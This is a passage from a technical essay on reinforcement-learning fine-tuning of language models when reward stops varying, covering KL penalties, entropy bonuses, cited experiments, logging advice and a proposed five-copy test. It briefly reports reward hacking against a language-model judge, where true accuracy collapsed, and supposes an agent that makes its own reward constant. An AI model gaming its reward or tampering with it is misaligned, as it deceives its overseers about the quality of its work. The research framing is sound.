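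The damage to readability stayed local in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but other models did worse on the tests as training continued. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's test scores began to fall after about 100 steps when it trained on one problem, but rose for longer when it trained on four or 16. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's scores began to fall before step 200 in almost every setup. Both models had already been trained extensively after pretraining, so they probably had more existing ability to lose than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model needs more examples to stay stable, but they don't test whether the regularizers contributed to its decline.

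### A KL penalty with nothing to undo

The experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* comes closest to a full dataset with constant reward. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on 190 MATH problems that the model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. Training used $\beta = 0.001$, eight responses per prompt and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update. The paper concludes that such problems hold the policy in place and don't improve its abilities.

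The result provides little evidence about whether a trained policy would return to its reference, because this policy started at the reference. When the two policies agree, the gradient of a KL penalty is zero for every sample, so the penalty could dominate only after something else had moved the model slightly.

Rare exceptions to the constant reward could have done that. If the model fails a problem once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 60% chance of seeing no failures in 512 attempts. A batch of 128 such problems with eight responses each would still contain about one failure on average. The paper also plots the average advantage, but GRPO's advantages average to zero within every group, so the plot can't show whether a few groups still had varying rewards.

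The same paper's one-problem runs show that a reward that looks constant can easily start to vary. The researchers trained the model on ten hard problems, one at a time. In seven of these runs, the average reward started at 0.00 to two decimal places. Four of the seven ended at 0.98 or 0.99, because the model eventually found a rewarded answer and training made that answer more likely.

The reward stayed at 0.00 in the other three runs, and those models hardly changed. They scored 63.6, 64.0 and 62.8 on MATH-500, compared with 64.0 before training. The reward was also stuck at zero in Wang and colleagues' run with the unmatchable answer key, yet the score rose by about 25 points. Their entropy bonus probably explains the difference, since the settings for the one-problem runs list only a KL penalty. The models in the one-problem runs also had less to gain from format correction.

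### A KL penalty that undid earlier training

A run can show a return to the reference only if it starts from a policy that has already moved away from it. While developing Skywork-OR1, He, Liu and colleagues produced such a policy by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with $\beta = 0.001$ and the original model as the reference. They then continued from the trained model in two runs, one with the same penalty and one without. Both runs used batches of 256 prompts, 16 responses per prompt and a limit of 16,000 tokens.

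With the KL penalty, the KL divergence fell rapidly toward zero, and the AIME 2024 score improved little once the policy was close to its reference. The Skywork-OR1 recipe therefore has no KL penalty.

Of the four studies, only this one shows a trained language model returning toward its reference, and the return happened at a coefficient that many recipes use. Rewards still varied in this run, but the reward gradient was too weak to stop the return, which suggests that a constant reward wouldn't have stopped it either. The run can't show how far or how fast the policy would have gone with no reward gradient.

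He, Liu and colleagues don't explain why the same penalty allowed the policy to move away in the first stage but pulled it back in the second. Response length may be part of the reason. Their first stages typically used a limit of 8,000 tokens, and responses that reached the limit scored zero. In the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model they trained this way, about 40% of responses initially hit the limit, and the model learned to write much shorter ones. On AIME 2024, the average length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Once the limit was 16,000 tokens, short responses mattered much less for the reward, so the penalty could undo that part of the training.

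The policy can also behave differently from its reference even when the divergence is near zero. He, Liu and colleagues calculate the penalty per token, and small differences add up over long responses. An average of 0.001 per token comes to 10 over a 10,000-token response, which leaves room for very different solutions. This may be why the AIME 2024 score stalled instead of falling back to where it began.

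*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of unusually long training runs, supports the main finding. It also reports that the KL penalty can increasingly dominate the loss as training goes on, so the policy changes less and less. The researchers kept the penalty because it made training more stable and preserved entropy, but they periodically replaced the reference with a recent version of the policy and restarted the optimizer. Under constant reward, restarting the optimizer would erase Adam's record of old reward gradients, so any later drift would begin without the usual delay.

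### A run that got stuck at zero

In the other runs, training continued with a reward that was missing, almost always at its maximum, or still varying. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) describe a run in which almost every response failed in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. They compared six training methods on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, using LoRA, 8,000 problems and eight responses per prompt. One method, Clip-Cov, suppresses the few token updates that would reduce entropy most.

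The 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600. At step 4,000 it scored 0.2%, or one problem out of 500, and it stayed near zero for the rest of the run. (The results table gives 72.8% for the same model at step 3,600, with no explanation for the difference, but the collapse is just as clear with either figure.) Responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The reward depended entirely on that answer, so nearly every response received a reward of zero.

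Around the time of the collapse, most updates had no variation in reward, and Clip-Cov's own correction wasn't active either. Yu and colleagues suggest that the run had entered a self-reinforcing state of near-total failure. This matches the earlier argument that training can restore a behavior only if some responses still succeed. Gao and Gao's runs with mismatched rounding ended the same way, with every response wrong and no gradient left.

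The run also gives some evidence about whether a policy returns to the original model. That model scored 36.0% on MATH500, so a strong enough pull toward it should have brought the score back up from zero, but the score didn't recover. Yu and colleagues don't state whether they used a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or weight decay, so the pull may have been absent or too weak. With LoRA, weight decay alone would lead back to the original model, but at typical settings it would take far longer than a run like this one.

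For the same reason, the collapse itself can't be attributed to a regularizer. It began while rewards still varied, and Yu and colleagues used only one random seed. Their five other methods didn't fail this way on the same model, and neither did Clip-Cov on the smaller one.

Once every response received the same reward, the model kept writing until the program cut it off. If an agent that made its own reward constant behaved like this model, it wouldn't go idle.

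### Drift, return and erosion

The evidence for random drift is the strongest of the three. Wang and colleagues saw it with no reward. He, Liu and colleagues also saw entropy rise until the model collapsed at several fixed coefficients, even though their rewards still varied. A token-by-token entropy bonus can therefore make a language model collapse within an ordinary training run. When the KL penalty was the only active regularizer and the reward stayed at zero, the model hardly changed, which also fits the theory.

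The evidence for return comes mainly from the second stage of the Skywork-OR1 experiment, with general support from *Scaling Up RL*. The evidence for erosion is even weaker. The theory predicts unreadable solutions, but training on one heavily repeated problem is an extreme setting, and nobody has separated the effect of the regularizers from that of overfitting. The four studies also measured mostly mathematics, so they can't show what happened to the models' other skills.

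Experiments with random rewards don't show what happens when the reward is constant. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to probe what a model can already do. These rewards carry no information about quality, but they still differ between responses to the same prompt. The advantages therefore aren't zero, and every update pushes the policy toward whichever responses happened to score well.

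The missing experiment would start from a trained policy, keep its existing optimizer state and give every response the same reward. Wang and colleagues' entropy-only runs had neither a trained policy nor its optimizer state, and the Skywork-OR1 run did not have a constant reward. This gap most affects predictions of speed, because the delay before a regularizer produces full-sized steps depends heavily on the optimizer's settings, and none of these runs measured that delay.

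## How to test a training run and choose what to change

Anyone with a saved checkpoint can run the missing experiment on their own model. The result should predict that model's drift better than a general formula would, because the experiment uses the real optimizer settings. The test is worth running only if reward has stopped varying, which a good log can show.

### What to log

Six quantities are enough to recognize most kinds of drift:

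- the share of zero-variance groups, counted before any filtering, with all-right and all-wrong groups listed separately
- the size of the gradient from each loss term (reward, KL and entropy), computed separately and before clipping
- entropy per token
- KL divergence from the reference policy
- KL divergence from the checkpoint saved when reward became constant
- scores on behaviors that the reward doesn't measure

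*Scaling Up RL* tracked KL divergence, entropy, response length and validation scores to decide when to intervene. These measures can show that something has changed. Computing the gradient of each loss term separately helps identify which term is responsible, and the KL divergence from the checkpoint where reward became constant shows how far the policy has moved since then.

Entropy and both KL divergences should be measured on a fixed set of prompts, so that a change of dataset doesn't look like a change of policy. Computing the gradient of each loss term separately takes an extra backward pass per term, but once every 50 steps is enough. Weight decay isn't part of the loss, so the log should include the norm of the weight vector. Adam can take a full-sized step even when the gradient is small, so it also helps to record how far the weights moved.

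Unmeasured behaviors worth testing include readability, skills outside the training prompts, and response length on problems the model already solves. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning directly from a base model and found that its responses to simple questions kept getting longer even when it already answered them perfectly. These tests also need enough samples. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

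A flat reward may also come from a bug or cheating. For a reward stuck at zero, Verma recommends checking the variance within groups, the code that extracts the answer, and the format reward. A reward stuck near its maximum should be checked with a scorer that the policy can't influence. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with another language model as the judge. Without a regularizer, the trained model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

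### Checking whether reward is constant everywhere

A quick test without training can often show whether reward is constant everywhere or only on the outputs the policy usually produces. The test is to sample responses from the policy at a higher temperature and from the reference policy, then score them all with the real reward. If the scores differ, reward is constant only on the policy's usual outputs. If they are all equal, reward may still vary on outputs outside the sample.

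A long series of successes from the current policy is weaker evidence. If 1,024 responses contain no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

### Reading the log

| What the log shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| KL from the reference falls and the text stays fluent | KL penalty |
| Entropy rises past the reference policy's level | Entropy bonus |
| KL from the checkpoint stays near zero | No active regularizer, or Adam's delay hasn't ended |
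| KL from the checkpoint grows, with no trend in the other measures | Noise, for example from k1 in the loss |
| Entropy falls and some groups are mixed | Reward that still varies |
| The weights shrink but the outputs barely change | Weight decay |

None of these patterns is conclusive. In the two-action policy, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty both begin by lowering $p$ from 0.9 toward the reference's 0.6, so the KL from the reference falls from 0.23 to zero in both cases. The entropy bonus then keeps lowering $p$ to 0.5, which raises the KL to 0.02. Measuring each term's gradient separately would distinguish the two from the start.

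How fast the KL from the checkpoint grows also helps distinguish steady drift from a random walk. For small changes, this KL is proportional to the squared distance the policy has moved, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the KL if the policy drifts steadily at a constant speed, but only doubles it if the policy follows a random walk.

A test score alone gives little evidence about what caused a change in performance. When He and colleagues trained an early 32-billion-parameter version of Skywork-OR1 on an existing mathematics dataset, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell sharply after 300 steps and eventually returned to its starting level. Matching accuracy doesn't establish a return to the reference policy, because two very different policies can have the same accuracy. Their final recipe also has no KL penalty to pull the policy back. Measuring the KL from the starting model would have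 helped show whether the policy had returned to it.

### A test with five copies

The controlled test starts from a checkpoint that earns constant reward and has clearly moved away from its reference. Make five copies, including the optimizer state, and give every response a reward of 1 before the program computes advantages. Then train the copies on the same prompts at the same learning rate, with different regularizers:

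| Copy | Expected result | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | The weights coast for about 9 to 12 times the learning rate, then stop | Any later movement, which would point to a hidden loss term or a reward that isn't fixed |
| Entropy bonus only | After a delay, entropy rises past the reference's level and test scores eventually collapse | Entropy that falls, or stays flat long after the delay |
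| KL penalty only | After a delay, KL from the reference falls and trained skills fade, but the text stays fluent | KL that stays flat or rises, which would suggest k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward |
| Weight decay only | At typical language-model settings, almost the same as no regularizer | A visible change within a few thousand steps, which would suggest an L2 penalty or a decay that ignores the learning rate |
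| All three | The policy moves toward a more random version of the reference, at a temperature of roughly $1+\tau/\beta$ | Entropy that settles far from that level |

Several settings can spoil the test. Any filter that drops zero-variance groups must be off, because with a constant reward it would drop every group. The copies without a KL or entropy term still need a loss with a zero gradient, because AdamW skips weights that have no gradient at all. If the real run subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, only the task reward should be held constant, and the penalty should still be subtracted from it. Any rule that adjusts $\beta$ or $\tau$ should also stay on, since it can stop the drift early.

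The copies have to train for longer than Adam's delay, which can be calculated from $\beta_2$ and the logged gradient sizes using the earlier formula. If that takes too much compute, training a second set of copies with a cleared optimizer state can show the direction of the drift sooner, but not when it would begin in the real run.

The movements of the copies with one regularizer each won't add up to the movement of the copy with all three. This is because Adam can take full-sized steps for a single weak term, and its steps don't become three times larger when there are three terms.

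A sixth copy, with all three regularizers and the real reward, is worth the extra compute. If this copy keeps a behavior that the fixed-reward copy loses, the real reward maintains that behavior. If the sixth copy doesn't change noticeably over the number of updates left in the real run, the training settings don't need to change.

### Dropping zero-variance groups

Skywork-OR1 drops groups whose responses all get the same reward, to stop the KL and entropy terms from gaining weight relative to the reward term. The regularizers still act on groups with mixed rewards, though, and those updates can also change the policy on other prompts through shared parameters.

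Dropping only a constant-reward group is safer than dropping its whole prompt, because the prompt stays in the dataset and its next mixed group will contribute to training. Skywork-OR1 drops both. At the start of each training stage, it removes every prompt that the model always solved in the previous stage. If the model later gets worse at one of those prompts, training won't sample the failures that would correct it.

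Some programs keep sampling until they have a full batch of mixed groups. This takes five times as many responses if 80% of groups have zero variance, and 100 times as many if 99% do. With a constant reward, the program would never fill the batch. The extra sampling slows training noticeably, since Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *No Prompt Left Behind* that generating responses takes about half the time of a training step.

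### Giving those groups a substitute signal

Le and colleagues propose using the groups instead. Their method, RL-ZVP, gives each token in a zero-variance group an advantage based on the policy's entropy $H_t$ at that position:

$$A_t = \begin{cases}\alpha H_t & \text{if every response is right,}\\ -\alpha\,(H_{\max}-H_t) & \text{if every response is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the response. Correct responses become more likely, mostly through the tokens where the policy was unsure. Wrong ones become less likely, but the method spares those uncertain tokens so that the policy can still explore other paths.

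In mathematics experiments, RL-ZVP beat plain GRPO by an average of 2.8 percentage points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. It also did better on average than two filtering methods that generated three to five times as many responses. But the result depends on $\alpha$. On three of the tests, the smaller model averaged 46.8% with $\alpha = 0.05$, 49.9% with 0.1 and 45.8% with 0.3. With GRPO, it averaged 46.8%.

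When reward is constant everywhere, RL-ZVP adds noise to the gradient but no information about which responses are better. In an all-correct group, the advantage at each position depends on the text so far, not on which token comes next. With constant reward, the average gradient is therefore zero, as in a plain policy gradient, except that GRPO's division by response length pushes toward shorter responses. If wrong answers are possible, all-correct groups exclude them, so the average update favors correct answers.

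A different approach is to look for responses that earn a different reward. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, sample half of each group normally. For the other half, after an ordinary opening, they choose with equal probability among the few most likely tokens. The variance of the combined group is

$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac12(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)+\tfrac14(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2,$$

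where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the rewards in each half. If all four normal responses are right and one of the four exploratory ones is wrong, the variance is 0.11 instead of zero, and the group produces an ordinary reward gradient.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MATH, which the model already mostly solved. It scored 41.7% on the harder AIME 2025 problems, compared with 26.6% after training with plain GRPO. They also suggest that the contrast between the halves helps when every response is correct, but every term in the formula is zero in that case.

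If wider sampling produces no difference in reward, the remaining option is to change what the reward measures. Tang and colleagues' model added endless garbled text after its answer, and they stopped this by giving credit only to responses that ended properly.

### Resetting the reference policy

Once a recent copy of the policy becomes the reference, the KL penalty has almost no effect under constant reward because the policy is already close to the reference. If an entropy bonus is still active, it moves the policy away from the new reference until the bonus and the penalty balance.

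When rewards vary, resets let the policy move further under the same penalty. Ackermann and colleagues show that $i$ rounds of training with a reset between rounds have the same best policy as a single round with coefficient $\beta/i$. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.3$, training could raise a 1% success rate to only 22%. A second round after a reset could raise it to 89%.

In the paper's experiments, none of the $\beta$ values tried with a fixed reference policy, including lower ones, worked as well as resets. On a summarization task, a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time when trained with resets, compared with 62.2% with a fixed reference policy. The paper's explanation is that resets guide training toward policies on which the learned reward model is more accurate. Resets didn't help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 82.0% with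 them and 82.5% without.

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to use resets with a strong penalty. If each round gets close enough to its best policy, on most prompts the model keeps producing the best responses at least half as often as the base model did.

Resetting the reference to the current policy preserves whatever the policy has learned, including its faults. Suppose the original reference wrote unreadable solutions 1% of the time and the current policy does so 90% of the time. Under constant reward, a KL penalty would bring the rate back to 1% without a reset but hold it at 90% after one. With $\beta = 0.05$ and no entropy bonus, returning to 1% after the reset would take an extra reward of 0.34 for readable solutions.

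*Scaling Up RL* resets the reference policy when validation scores fall or stop improving, or when the KL suddenly rises. The newest policy is most likely to have a fault at these times, so it's safer to reset to the latest snapshot that passed tests of behaviors the reward doesn't measure.

### Removing the KL penalty

Removing the penalty stops the policy from returning to the reference, but developers disagree about whether this is safe. He et al. removed it from Skywork-OR1 because it held back later training. Ackermann et al. report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped it, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

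*Ring-Zero* is the strongest case for keeping the penalty. Tang and colleagues trained a 104-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed and reward eventually crashed, while the run with it remained stable. The instability involved a mismatch between the program that generates responses and the one that computes gradients. Rounding makes them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the training method amplifies these differences as it amplifies unlikely tokens. Without the penalty, the mismatch kept growing.

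Skywork-OR1 started from a model that already reasoned well and did better without the penalty, while *Ring-Zero* started from a base model and needed it. Both results run counter to one explanation for the disagreement, which *Scaling Up RL* offers, that removing the penalty suits base models and keeping it benefits models that already reason well.

The amount of reward signal left may explain part of the difference. In Skywork-OR1's second stage, the reward gradient was too weak to stop the penalty from undoing earlier training. In *Ring-Zero*, the reward gradient was still driving fast learning, and the penalty limited the damage from its errors. But neither study reports the share of mixed groups in its KL comparison, and their recipes differ in other ways:

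| | Skywork-OR1 | *Ring-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Reference | Original model | Replaced every 400 steps |
| Updates per batch | 2 | 16, later 8 |
| Entropy control | Target of 0.2 per token | None described |

The mild, moving penalty in *Ring-Zero* is much less restrictive than the one Skywork-OR1 rejected. Skywork-OR1 also had another defense against entropy collapse after dropping the penalty.

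Ackermann and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they changed only the regularizer and the type of reward. The figures are true accuracy on grade-school mathematics:

| Model and reward | No regularizer | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule-based | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5B, rule-based | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5B, language-model judge | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5B, language-model judge | 1.9% | 55.5% |

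The penalty helped when the model could get high scores from the judge for bad answers, but it lowered accuracy or made little difference when a rule checked the answer. This suggests that the penalty is useful when the reward gradient contains errors, whether from a judge or from rounding. The penalty does more harm when little reward signal remains, because a weak reward gradient can't offset the pull toward the reference.

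If reward is constant everywhere, removing the penalty better preserves trained behavior. GRPO multiplies the mismatch between the two programs by an advantage of zero, so the mismatch cannot cause the instability seen in *Ring-Zero*. If reward is constant only on the outputs the policy produces, a weak penalty toward a recent, tested reference is safer, because every failure brings back a reward gradient that may contain errors. Tang and colleagues later dropped the penalty, after they had reduced the mismatch by fine-tuning the base model on the trained model's short, correct solutions.

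A run that drops the KL penalty toward the reference policy should also drop any fixed entropy bonus. Otherwise the policy will move toward a uniform distribution, rather than toward the more random version of the reference that the two terms produce together.

Another option is to replace the KL penalty with the *gradient regularization* that Ackermann and colleagues propose, which penalizes the squared length of the reward gradient. It outperformed the KL penalty in all four comparisons above. Under constant reward, the reward gradient is zero, so this penalty is also zero and causes no drift.

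### Lowering the learning rate or stopping

A lower learning rate slows drift and learning equally, and it doesn't change which policy the regularizers eventually produce. At a tenth of the learning rate, Adam needs ten times as many full-sized steps to move the policy as far, but the delay before those steps begin stays the same. A lower rate is therefore useful for slowing the drift while the five-copy test runs.

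Stopping makes sense if wider sampling finds no difference in reward and nobody plans to change the reward. Any further change to the policy would come from the regularizers, the optimizer or noise.

If rewards still differ on rare responses, it may be too early to stop training. For example, the model trained on the sail problem kept improving on other tests after it had almost mastered that problem. Ackermann and colleagues also found that a learned reward model's errors on the policy's outputs fell only after reward had leveled off.

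Average reward is a poor guide to the best stopping point. Ackermann and colleagues grouped MATH test questions by how often the base model solved that kind of question. In one of their runs without a regularizer, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Differences this small could be noise in a single run, but they are a reason to save checkpoints regularly and choose between them using separate scores for easy and hard problems.
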